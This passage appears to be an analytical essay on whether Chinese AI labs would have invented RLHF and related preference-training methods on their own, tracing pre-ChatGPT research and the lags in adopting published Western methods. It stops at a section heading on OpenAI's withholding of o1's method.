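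Part of this picture came from Stephen Hsu, an American physicist who follows Chinese science closely. In a comment from the same month, reproduced in Larks (2024), *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, Gwern drew on Hsu for the idea that Chinese science rewards safe, easily cited work and avoids daring leaps. Hsu replied that the West has careerist cliques too, and that Chinese institutions do pursue big breakthroughs, especially obvious ones such as AI. His correction is compatible with the sceptics' case, because preference training became an obvious target only after ChatGPT.

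Gwern gave readers questions to ask themselves 6, 12 and 18 months later.

| Date | Question | Answer | Did it fit the bear case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Are you reading research papers in Mandarin or in English? | English, including DeepSeek's | Yes |
| May 2025 | Where did the result that everyone is rushing to imitate come from? | China | No |
| November 2025 | Is the best AI data centre in mainland China? | No, in the United States | Yes |
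| May 2026 | Do you use a Chinese model for the hardest tasks because it is undeniably better? | No | Yes |

Gwern's prediction that nothing in models like DeepSeek's would stir much excitement proved plainly wrong within two months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without all the details of its implementation, and researchers worked to rebuild the Chinese result. By May there were enough replications to need a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). But R1 was itself a response to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, so the failed prediction does not refute the claim that Chinese labs chase Western results.

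In November 2025 the largest site in Epoch AI's data was Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta, with computing power equal to about 370,000 H100s, while Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had 66,000. The data leave out many sites, but a missing Chinese one would have had to be more than five times the size of Zhangbei to exceed Atlanta. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. Lambert found that Chinese developers themselves were devoted to Claude, which is nominally banned in China, and he put Chinese models three to nine months behind the American frontier, close to the six months in the essay.

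Gwern's score of three out of four is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who believed firmly in Chinese inventiveness could also have expected English papers, bigger American data centres and no undeniable Chinese lead by 2026. Only the question about imitation clearly separated the two views, and it went against Gwern. Gwern also acknowledged not holding all of the essay's views strongly and not reading Mandarin. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, took a harder line and accused forecasters of underestimating China and then refusing to admit it. There was no agreement in the discussion on what would count as being wrong. One commenter replied that DeepSeek's models were impressive but had not advanced the absolute frontier, and another that everyone had expected fast following.

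Gwern has a low opinion of Chinese invention but no faith in secrecy or long leads. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern imagines that America builds human-level AI first and gives it a lead of a year, or two at most. After that, rivals know it can be done and increasingly know how, and they can borrow, steal or imitate the rest.

### Where the two views part

Both camps can agree that Chinese developers catch up within months of a public demonstration, so another example of this won't resolve their disagreement. The work Chinese labs were doing before ChatGPT is better evidence. If some of them were already collecting human ratings or training reward models for their chatbots, Yao's account of caution is too strong for those years. If they had good base models but had barely started on post-training, the account looks about right.

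The camps also interpret the same delays differently. Suppose a Chinese developer first uses a method eight months after a Western lab publishes it. Someone who believes the invention was inevitable concludes that nobody there needed the method sooner. A sceptic concludes that if adoption took eight months even with published instructions, inventing the method independently would have taken far longer. The length of the delay is consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of what the developer was doing in the meantime.

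Matching an undisclosed method is a better test, because the lab must have worked out part of it or got it some other way. Sceptics can still say that the lab learned from the product where to look. Their case would be weaker if Chinese labs had come up with important methods that no Western lab had demonstrated. People can reasonably disagree about whether DeepSeek's GRPO is a large enough step to count as a new line of work, since it is new and widely used but simplifies an American algorithm.

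Finally, withholding papers would achieve little if Chinese labs get the knowledge they depend on from released code, the outputs of public models or people who change jobs, such as Yao, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent.

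## Who was working on the pieces before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, no lab had seen a commercial hit that depended on human feedback, so work from those years shows who took up these methods without that incentive. Because OpenAI's papers were already public, most of the Chinese work shows only whether researchers would pursue an unproven idea, and little of it shows whether they would have had the idea themselves.

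### One circle of colleagues

Full RLHF for language models came from a small group of people who knew each other. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote all three founding papers, published in 2017, 2019 and 2020. Amodei was Christiano's manager in 2017 and persuaded him to use real human judgments straight away instead of simulated ones. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and was more convinced than Christiano that they should try the method on language. In 2018 he started the larger team that ran the GPT-2 experiments.

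The other Western labs that had RLHF by 2022 drew on the same people. Irving left for DeepMind, where Jan Leike and two others who had worked on the 2017 paper were already employed. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and took over the team there when Christiano left at the start of 2021. Amodei and Tom Brown, who had worked on both the 2017 and the 2019 papers, co-founded Anthropic that year with other former OpenAI staff. RLHF at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic is therefore closer to one discovery than to three, which is the pattern Habryka pointed to.

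### Ratings and rewards elsewhere in the West

Several groups outside this circle trained text systems on human reactions, mostly at universities and on a small scale. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used ratings from eBay shoppers, who could give up to five stars to the site's Spanish translations of English product titles. The researchers had 148,000 of these ratings but could not improve the translations with them. Shoppers gave the translated title of one listing for bean seeds a single star, while bilingual experts gave it 4.66. In a sample of 1,000 titles, the experts' ratings had no correlation with the shoppers', and the experts barely agreed among themselves. The researchers had more success with clicks. If a shopper searched in Spanish and then clicked on a title, the researchers rewarded the translation for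 matching the words of the search.

A month later, in May 2018, a Heidelberg group got further with a handful of students. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 people rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 people compare them in pairs. They trained a model to predict the ratings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The translation system gained more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. They also fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the pairwise choices, as OpenAI did, but this worked less well than the plain ratings. The work came sixteen months before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, but it drew on earlier research, citing the 2017 paper and one from 2009, and its model could only translate.

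*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) describes work at MIT by Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who thought asking people for explicit judgments would not scale. They put more than 40 chatbots online and computed rewards from people's reactions, such as whether they sounded pleased and how long they kept talking. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the model for drifting from its pretrained version. Ziegler and colleagues took their own KL penalty from this paper and an earlier one by Jaques, so one of the two terms in OpenAI's reward formula came from outside the circle.

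The closest match to OpenAI's work appeared in the same month, September 2019, from Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University in Israel. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) trained a reward model on 2,500 human ratings of news summaries that another team had collected, then used it in place of ROUGE, the usual word-overlap score, to train a summariser. Human judges preferred the result for 75 percent of the articles tested, against 15 percent for the version trained on ROUGE. Böhm and colleagues do not cite the 2017 paper, but they cite the Heidelberg group, which does, so the idea may have reached them second-hand. Their use of reinforcement learning was narrower than OpenAI's, because it only taught the system which sentences to pick out of an article.

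If the invention is defined broadly, as learning a reward from human ratings and training a text system on it, at least two groups outside the circle had it by September 2019. Only OpenAI meets a narrower definition, which requires doing this to a large general-purpose language model and then continuing for years. Even the broad version was rare, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) still described learning from real-world human feedback as "scarcely researched".

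The published results gave outsiders good reasons to stay away from training on human ratings. The eBay ratings were mostly noise, and OpenAI's were also noisy at first. In its 2019 experiments, labellers and researchers agreed on the best of four texts only 38 to 46 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25. Stiennon and colleagues got agreement up to 77 percent on pairs, where guessing gives 50, by training the labellers carefully, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking their work throughout. Cost was not much of an obstacle to a small study, since any large Chinese university could have paid thirty students to rate translations.

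### What Chinese groups did

The best candidate for an unprompted Chinese invention comes from Beihang University in Beijing. In *Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation*, Zhou and Xu (2020) sought a better automatic way to judge stories and chatbot replies. They fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model, to read two texts and decide which was better or whether they were equally good. Most of the training pairs needed no human labels, because Zhou and Xu assumed that human writing beats machine writing and that a model's output later in training beats its earlier output. They then added judgments from 20 graduate students, which for dialogue raised the correlation between the fine-tuned model's ranking of chatbots and people's ranking from 0.60 to 0.76.

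Zhou and Xu also found that people agreed more when they compared texts than when they scored them one at a time. OpenAI's researchers had noticed much the same in their early experiments. The Beihang paper cites neither the 2017 nor the 2019 OpenAI paper. It appeared at a conference in February 2020, and because peer review takes months, Zhou and Xu probably did most of the work before OpenAI published its results on GPT-2.

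A Chinese university had something very like a reward model at about the same time as OpenAI, apparently without borrowing it. But Zhou and Xu used it to choose between settings and to decide when to stop training. It picked the best stopping point in nine trials out of ten, compared with three for perplexity, the standard measure. They did not feed its scores back to the language model as a reward, although Stiennon and colleagues later listed the paper among works that had used human feedback that way. Doing so would have turned a measuring tool into a training method. The step was small, since other researchers were already training dialogue models on rewards from learned classifiers.

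Another Chinese result from this period came out only two months after a similar Western one. In January 2021, *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), from Stanford, showed how to adapt a language model to a task without changing the model itself. The method puts a short run of trainable numbers in front of the input and adjusts only those, about 0.1 percent of the parameters. In March, *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced P-tuning, which inserts trainable numbers into the prompt. Most of that team worked at Tsinghua University, and it included Zhipu's Tang Jie. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey from that summer, treats the two methods as variants of one idea.

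The projects probably overlapped, since two months is little time to read a paper, build a rival method and test it, but the dates alone cannot prove that the Tsinghua team had the idea independently. The two groups also had different aims, with Li and Liang trying to generate text and Liu and colleagues trying to make GPT models do better on tests of knowledge and comprehension. Neither method makes a model follow instructions or refuse them. The episode is evidence that Chinese researchers were working at the frontier of adapting language models in 2021, but it does not show whether they would have turned to training on human preferences.

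On instruction tuning, the Chinese work openly followed Western papers. Google published FLAN in September 2021. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced a similar model called T0, and the researchers released the trained models and all their prompts. In January 2022, *ZeroPrompt* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), from the Chinese company Recurrent AI, stated that it used the same framework with many more tasks. Its senior researcher, Yang Zhilin, had also worked on P-tuning and later founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

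FLAN and T0 had used dozens of tasks, while Xu and colleagues had 1,110, most of them from the company's own business, such as detecting whether someone had promised a customer a refund. They trained on 824 and tested on the rest. With that many tasks, a model with 0.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 12 billion. The number of tasks also mattered more than the number of examples per task. The small model scored 87.3 with 800 tasks of 128 examples each, but 82.5 with 80 tasks of ten times as many examples each. The benefit was less consistent on public tasks unlike the company's own. This looks like productive fast following, since within four months of FLAN a Chinese company had adopted the method and learned something new about it.

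### Baidu's chatbot

Baidu came closest to RLHF. *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2022) started from PLATO-XL, a Chinese dialogue model with 11 billion parameters trained on social media comments. An annotator opened a conversation, for instance by asking what to do about a cat that sheds in spring. The model offered seven replies, and the annotator picked one, edited one or wrote a new one. Each conversation continued this way for at least seven rounds. Annotators produced 6,838 conversations and accepted a reply unchanged only 18 percent of the time.

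Each choice also contained a preference, at no extra cost. Whatever reply the annotator settled on was presumably better than the machine's other suggestions, and those were presumably better than a reply taken at random from elsewhere in the data. Lu and colleagues trained one model to write replies and to score them, using this loss for the scores:

loss = −⅓ [ log σ(s_H − s_M) + log σ(s_H − s_R) + log σ(s_M − s_R) ]

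s_H is the score of the annotator's reply, s_M that of a rejected machine reply and s_R that of the random reply. Each term is OpenAI's reward-model loss applied to one pair. If the three scores are 2, 1 and −1, the loss is 0.16. If the model swaps the first two scores, the loss rises to 0.50.

Lu and colleagues' model drafted several replies to each user message, scored them and sent the one with the highest score. They did no reinforcement learning. Raters judged on a scale from 0 to 2 whether they would want a long conversation with the chatbot, and PLATO-XL scored 1.24. Imitating the annotators' replies raised that to 1.60, and adding the preference training and the ranking raised it to 1.86. Imitation therefore supplied nearly 60 percent of the gain, which fits Christiano's view that it accounts for much of the improvement, though the rest of the gain was still substantial.

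A censor could use this method as it stands, by telling the annotators to prefer refusals on forbidden subjects.

Baidu published this in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, so not all Chinese labs ignored human feedback until they saw that product. But the paper came five months after InstructGPT's, which Lu and colleagues cite along with work by Anthropic and Google. They chose to rank replies instead of sorting them into good and bad partly because Anthropic's researchers had found that ranking works better. They also warned that the reinforcement learning step can damage a model's other abilities if a developer pushes it too far. A sceptic could take this as the caution Yao describes. It could equally have been good engineering, because ranking gave a small team much of the benefit with eight GPUs and a much lower risk of failure.

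| Work | Where | Date | What people supplied | Learned reward model? | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Heidelberg | May 2018 | Ratings of translations | Yes | Yes |
| Jaques and colleagues | MIT | July 2019 | Reactions in conversation | No | Yes |
| Böhm and colleagues | Darmstadt, Bar-Ilan | September 2019 | Ratings of summaries | Yes | Yes, to pick sentences |
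| Ziegler and colleagues | OpenAI | September 2019 | Choices among four texts | Yes | Yes |
| Zhou and Xu | Beihang | February 2020 | Scores for stories and replies | Yes, as a judge | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Baidu | August 2022 | Chosen and edited replies | Yes, to rank replies | No |

### The large base models

By 2022 several Chinese developers had base models of roughly GPT-3's size. Huawei and its partners had PanGu-alpha, with up to 200 billion parameters, and Baidu had ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion. Tsinghua and Zhipu followed with a 130-billion-parameter model. If Chinese labs had been doing serious preference training, one would expect to find it in these models.

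Preference training was apparently not yet routine among Chinese developers. In the conclusion of *GLM-130B* (2022), the Tsinghua and Zhipu team list what they learned about architecture, pretraining, stability and efficient inference. They also report tests for bias and toxicity, but they do not mention human preferences. In August 2022, eight months after ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Baidu researchers wrote that even the best Chinese chatbot had only been pretrained on social media. A company may have tried preference training without publishing it.

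These models may not have been good enough to make the effort worthwhile. Xu and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter PanGu-alpha and a similar Tsinghua model, CPM-2, on 27 Chinese tasks without giving them any examples. Both averaged about 40 out of 100. Their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on hundreds of other tasks, scored 69, and a model fine-tuned separately for each task scored 78. Some of that gap reflects missing instruction tuning rather than weaker ability, and the PanGu-alpha they tested was not the largest version. Still, a manager who saw those figures in early 2022 would have had better reason to spend a labelling budget on ordinary labelled examples, which could nearly double the score, than on collecting preferences.

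### How much the missing paper proves

No Chinese paper described here trains a language model by reinforcement learning on a reward learned from people. That should count slightly against independent invention. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that Chinese labs would have invented RLHF within a few years. If they would have, the chance of seeing no full Chinese version before ChatGPT might still be 80 percent, because the base models were weak and OpenAI had already published the method. If they would not have, the chance might be 95 percent. Seeing no such paper then lowers the probability of independent invention from 50 percent to 46 percent. These figures are guesses, but any plausible pair gives a small shift, and the shift would be even smaller if a Chinese paper has gone unnoticed.

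The Beihang comparator is strong evidence that Chinese researchers could have thought of learning from human comparisons. Baidu's chatbot suggests that a Chinese company would probably have built a usable assistant trained on preferences without adopting PPO, although it is unclear how soon it would have started without the American papers. There is no comparable evidence for the complete recipe.

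Company records could settle much of this. Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba must hold dated contracts with annotation firms and the instructions they gave annotators, and the history of their training code would show when somebody first wrote a reward model. Chinese patent applications may describe work that never became a paper, and they carry filing dates and usually become public after eighteen months. Master's and doctoral theses in Chinese might also record abandoned attempts. If people who had not read the 2017 paper trained a language model on human comparisons before September 2019, that would be strong evidence for independent invention.

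It would be almost as useful to find a record of a research manager who read Stiennon and colleagues' paper in 2020 or 2021 and turned the idea down, because the manager's reasons would help to decide between the two camps. Rejecting it because the lab's model was too weak would suggest that the lab would have adopted the idea as its models improved, whereas rejecting it because nobody had made money from it yet would suggest that the lab was waiting for someone else to go first.

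## How long adoption took after each Western publication

After ChatGPT, Chinese developers began to announce and then publish their own post-training, so their use of each method from 2023 onwards can be dated. A method's adoption lag is the time between its appearance in the West and its first documented use by a Chinese developer.

Adoption time can be measured from the paper's publication or from the release of the first product that let the public see the method working. The end point can be when a developer first claims to use the method, or when someone publishes the data, settings and results. For RLHF, adoption time ranges from under four months to eighteen months, depending on these choices.

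### Claims in March, details in September

In March 2023, Zhipu and Tsinghua claimed to have used RLHF for ChatGLM-6B, a small open model, and Baidu claimed the same for Ernie Bot, its competitor to ChatGPT. Outsiders can verify little from an announcement, and both teams had a reason to mention RLHF because many people saw it as the secret of ChatGPT's success. That August, *AIGC In China* (2023), a paper on generative AI in China, still gave RLHF much of the credit.

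In September, *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) gave the details of two chat models from Baichuan, a Beijing start-up. Baichuan fine-tuned a base model on more than 100,000 annotated examples, trained a reward model with the same loss as InstructGPT's, and ran PPO for 350 iterations. The reward model picked the right answer 81.5 percent of the time when annotators thought one answer was significantly better, but only 54.5 percent of the time when they were unsure, barely better than chance. Yang and colleagues also found that answers from other companies' models did not make the reward model more accurate.

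Alibaba published *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) the same month. The team writes that it followed the 2017 paper and InstructGPT. It pretrained its reward model on a large set of rougher comparisons, as Anthropic had done, and mixed original training text into the PPO stage, as OpenAI had done, to protect the model's other skills. Three annotators then ranked answers to 300 Chinese instructions. They preferred the RLHF model to the SFT-only version, though it still trailed GPT-4.

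Both teams were copying, but they also had to experiment. Alibaba's researchers found that mixing in pretraining text works only with much more of it than PPO data, and that giving it too much weight stops the model from learning the preferences. The companies also chose different values for β, which sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Alibaba used 0.04, while Baichuan started at 0.2 and lowered it to 0.005. If training makes a stock refusal a hundred times more likely, the penalty is 0.18 points of reward at Alibaba's setting, and it falls from 0.92 to 0.02 over Baichuan's training. Neither company could look up the right β, because it depends on how widely a particular reward model's scores are spread.

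Baichuan's report also gives an early sign of how developers used these methods to meet the state's content rules, which had come into force the month before. Ten safety experts directed 50 outsourced annotators, who wrote 200,000 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. Yang and colleagues then tested several chat models on seven kinds of risky prompt, including "sensitive topics". Baichuan's larger model scored 87.1 percent on sensitive topics, against 53.4 percent for Meta's Llama 2-Chat of the same size. On the other six kinds, which included profanity and financial privacy, the two models were within about a point of each other. Baichuan designed the test, so its model's lead is unsurprising. But if the sensitive topics included politics, as the regulations suggest, Baichuan had put effort into an area where Meta had not.

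### The lags

The table gives the dates for three older methods and one newer one. Each lag is the difference between two calendar months, so it can be off by up to a month. The lags are upper limits, because a university or a smaller company may have published an account earlier.

| Method | First Western paper | First public demonstration | First Chinese claim | Documented Chinese pipeline | Months from paper to claim / pipeline | Months from demonstration to claim / pipeline |
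|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for following instructions | InstructGPT, March 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | ChatGLM-6B and Ernie Bot, March 2023 | Baichuan 2 and Qwen, September 2023 | 12 / 18 | 4 / 10 |
| DPO | May 2023 | None apart from the paper | Baichuan 2, September 2023 | DeepSeek LLM, January 2024 | 4 / 8 | – |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | Baichuan 2, September 2023 (in part) | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 9 / 24 | 6 / 21 |
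| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Not established | Not established | – | – |

Chinese developers claimed in mid-March 2023 that they had used RLHF. This was twelve months after the InstructGPT paper of March 2022 and a little under four months after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

Measuring from InstructGPT also gives a shorter lag than measuring from earlier work on RLHF. The first Chinese claim to have used the method came 42 months after OpenAI first applied it to a language model, in September 2019, and 69 months after the 2017 paper. But the claims arrived together, within one season of ChatGPT's release, so adoption seems to have followed the product rather than the papers.

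Baidu's chatbot of August 2022, which learned from annotators' preferences without reinforcement learning, is an exception. If that counts as adoption, it happened before ChatGPT's release. It is hard to know how many other companies would have done the same if ChatGPT had come out a year later.

### When a paper was enough

No product drew attention to DPO. A chatbot trained with it looks to users much like one trained with PPO, so developers had to learn the method from the paper or the code. The Stanford paper appeared at the end of May 2023. Less than four months later, in September, Yang and colleagues reported using DPO at the start of their safety training, where they had only a small amount of annotated data on particular weaknesses.

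They mention it in a single sentence and give no settings or results, so the table counts the mention as a claim. DeepSeek's paper on its DeepSeek LLM models followed in January 2024. A comparison in *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) lists average scores of 6.43 for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model before DPO and 6.69 after it.

Chinese labs took a year to claim the use of RLHF after it was published, but less than four months to claim the use of DPO. Their ability to learn from published papers is unlikely to have improved enough to explain the difference. By the summer of 2023 they wanted preference training, had people collecting comparisons and had training pipelines to which they could add DPO. Most of the RLHF lag was therefore probably time in which few labs were trying to use it. DPO was also easier to adopt than PPO, so greater demand may explain only part of the difference.

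The DPO case also weakens the claim that Chinese developers generally wait for a product before adopting a method. They waited for proof that preference training was worthwhile, then adopted the next improvement on the basis of a paper. But Baichuan was already using PPO, so it could still have trained on preferences without the DPO paper, though less conveniently.

Part of Constitutional AI, a written list of principles, had reached a Chinese developer nine months after Anthropic's paper, apparently at least partly through Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Yang and colleagues had annotators label prompts as helpful or harmless using "key principles similar to Claude". They cite a conversation with Claude for this, although they cite Anthropic's paper elsewhere in their report.

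Baichuan did not use a model to do the judging, which is the part of the method that saves labour. DeepSeek did in December 2024, two years after Anthropic's paper. Its account of DeepSeek-V3 cites Constitutional AI and describes using the model's own votes on answers as feedback. The lag was therefore nine months for written principles and twenty-four months for AI feedback.

Chinese developers may have taken a long time to adopt AI feedback for reasons other than its difficulty. The method is attractive because it replaces human annotators, but Baichuan could hire 50 of them. A model must also be able to evaluate responses fairly well before its feedback is useful for training, and Chinese models were much better in late 2024 than in early 2023.

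OpenAI described deliberative alignment in December 2024, but we have no reliable date for its adoption by Chinese developers. The method trains a reasoning model to recall the developer's written safety rules and reason through them before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, but its safety training relied on an ordinary reward model.

Averaging the known lags makes adoption look faster than it was, because a lag can be measured only once a Chinese developer has adopted the method and said so. The slowest cases are left out, so the bias always runs in this direction. In a hypothetical example, four methods have lags of 4, 9, 12 and 40 months, which average about 16. An observer who looks after two years sees only the first three, which average about 8.

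### Meta and Google had the same papers

Large American companies that could read the same papers also lagged, so a twelve-month lag is weak evidence of Chinese backwardness. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, with a long paper on how it had applied RLHF.

| Developer | What it did | Date | Months after the InstructGPT paper | Months after ChatGPT |
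|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Opened Bard | March 2023 | 12 | 4 |
| Zhipu and Tsinghua; Baidu | Claimed RLHF for ChatGLM-6B and Ernie Bot | March 2023 | 12 | 4 |
| Meta | Documented RLHF for Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | 16 | 8 |
| Baichuan; Alibaba | Documented RLHF for Baichuan 2 and Qwen | September 2023 | 18 | 10 |

The extra Chinese lag is the Chinese figure minus the American one. It is zero for releasing a public chatbot and two months for documenting an RLHF pipeline. The Chinese reports came eighteen months after InstructGPT and Meta's came after sixteen, so most of the delay was not specific to China.

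Meta is a better comparison than Google. Google owned DeepMind, which had RLHF by 2022, so Google hardly needed to learn the method from OpenAI's papers. It probably took four months to release Bard for other reasons. Bard's launch also shows little about how Google trained it.

Meta's work may also have helped the Chinese teams. Yang and colleagues compare their reward model with Llama 2's and report that both become more accurate as the difference between two answers grows, so they had evidently read Meta's paper within about two months of its release. If it saved them a few weeks of trial and error, the extra lag would have been longer without it. The comparison covers only one American company and two Chinese ones, so a difference of two months could also be chance. It can rule out a Chinese delay of several years at this stage, but not a shorter one.

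The adoption times show that large Chinese and American companies responded to the same news at roughly the same speed. They can't show whether any of these companies would have invented the methods independently, because all of them had already seen the papers and ChatGPT. Habryka's observation that labs without ties to OpenAI did not pursue RLHF before ChatGPT applies to Meta as much as to labs in Beijing.

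### What a lag is made of

Baichuan's history shows that learning a method may take up little of the lag in adopting it. Yuan, in *Chinese AI startup Baichuan announces open-source Baichuan 2*, reports that Wang Xiaochuan, the former head of the search company Sogou, founded Baichuan in April 2023. InstructGPT had then been public for thirteen months, so the company did not exist for thirteen of the eighteen months in the table. In the remaining five, it trained base models, hired annotators, built the RLHF pipeline and tried DPO, so building the pipeline took at most five months with the published papers available. The team had help, including seven co-authors from Peking University, some of whom had recently published a dataset of human preferences about safety.

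Regulation can delay a release and make adoption look slower than it was. A company whose chatbot is ready in June but isn't licensed until August will appear two months slower if adoption is dated by public release. Baichuan released its new models on 6 September, about a week after the Chinese authorities had approved its service for public use, though it isn't clear that waiting for approval delayed these models, which anyone could download.

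Developers also differ in how soon they publish. Zhipu and Tsinghua claimed RLHF for ChatGLM-6B in March 2023, but *ChatGLM-RLHF*, which describes PPO and DPO on ChatGLM models, appeared thirteen months later, in April 2024. If this were the only Chinese paper, the lag from InstructGPT to a documented pipeline would be twenty-five months instead of eighteen. The paper also reports experiments on later models, so it isn't proof of exactly what the team did in early 2023.

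Compute and the quality of the base model also affect how quickly a lab adopts these methods, and their effects are hard to separate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Baichuan trained its base models on 1,024 A800s, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. Post-training needs far fewer chips, but a lab gets little from it before it has a base model worth tuning, so a chip shortage can still delay the use of RLHF.

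Even with all of this removed, a lag would not show how much withholding a paper would have delayed anyone, because it measures only the time developers took with the paper. Suppose a Chinese lab needed five months with the InstructGPT paper. Withholding it would have delayed the lab by two months if the lab would have needed seven without it, or by twenty-five if it would have needed thirty. The observed lag is five months in both cases.

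A lab that copies well would therefore be expected to have a short lag, and so would a lab that was close to finding the method itself. The citations help a little to distinguish the two, since Alibaba's and Baichuan's researchers name the papers they followed. But a team that could have worked out the reward-model loss itself would still have taken it from OpenAI's paper, because that was quicker.

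A long lag is just as ambiguous. The two-year lag for Constitutional AI could mean that the method was hard to copy or that Chinese developers didn't need it. Lags are most useful for ruling out explanations. For example, a company that had a working pipeline five months after its founding didn't need years of practice to make the method work, at least when it could draw on papers, released code and experienced colleagues.

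### The capability gap measures something else

People often answer questions about Chinese dependence with a single number for how far behind Chinese models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the best current figure for models with public weights. For each of these models, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on a common index, and counts the days since.

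On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. American labs may have reached the same score even earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

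The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise an October analysis by Epoch AI in which the leading open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The analysis also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

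The choice of test affects the measured gap as much as the subject does. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions, possibly because developers can prepare for public questions, on purpose or by accident. Lambert's impression of three to nine months covers most of this range.

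These figures compare whole models, so they reflect chips, data, engineering, post-training and each company's decision about when to release. They don't measure how long Chinese developers took to adopt a published Western method. American developers can be further behind the frontier than Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi, and difficulty getting American papers would not explain that lag.

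The two kinds of lag can also differ widely for the same model. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's composite score in December 2024, with 94.1 against 95.5. OpenAI had released GPT-4o that May, so DeepSeek was about seven months behind on capability, but DeepSeek-V3's lag for Constitutional AI was 24 months. Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern. Meta had a fully documented RLHF pipeline eight months after ChatGPT, yet the largest Llama 2 model scored 39.9 on an earlier version of the composite, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. That gap was probably mostly due to Meta's weaker base model.

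A small capability gap also doesn't show how much a developer uses alignment methods. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers an evaluation of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 by the non-profit SaferAI. The model was only a few months behind the leading American ones on cybersecurity and biology, but it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks the evaluators gave it. Zhipu had claimed to use RLHF about three years earlier and had since published a paper on it. The company knew how to train a model to refuse, so the lack of refusals probably reflects what it chose to train for.

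## What happened when OpenAI withheld the method behind o1

The adoption lags for RLHF, DPO and Constitutional AI all start from a published paper, so they can't show how long Chinese developers would have taken without one. OpenAI's o1 comes closer to testing this. It was the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, to users on 12 September 2024 but didn't publish the method. This is roughly counterfactual A, in which the product is public but the paper isn't.

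The experiment is not a clean one, because OpenAI gave away part of the secret on the first day.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, describes the general approach in one sentence: a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm teaches the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer. Two charts show the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI also published several examples of o1-preview's reasoning and said that the model had learned through training to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck.

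Rivals could see from the scores how much the method improved performance. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 percent.

OpenAI did not explain the algorithm behind o1, describe the training questions or say how it rewarded the answers. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, who saw only a summary that the model wrote. The software developer Simon Willison points out in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers who used o1 through its API paid for reasoning they could not read.

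OpenAI gave a safety reason for hiding o1's raw chains of thought. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for problems such as manipulation, so it could not train the model to make that reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show users unfiltered thoughts. But it also listed "competitive advantage" as a reason. A rival with the raw chains could have trained its own model on them.

### Whether the post gave the idea away

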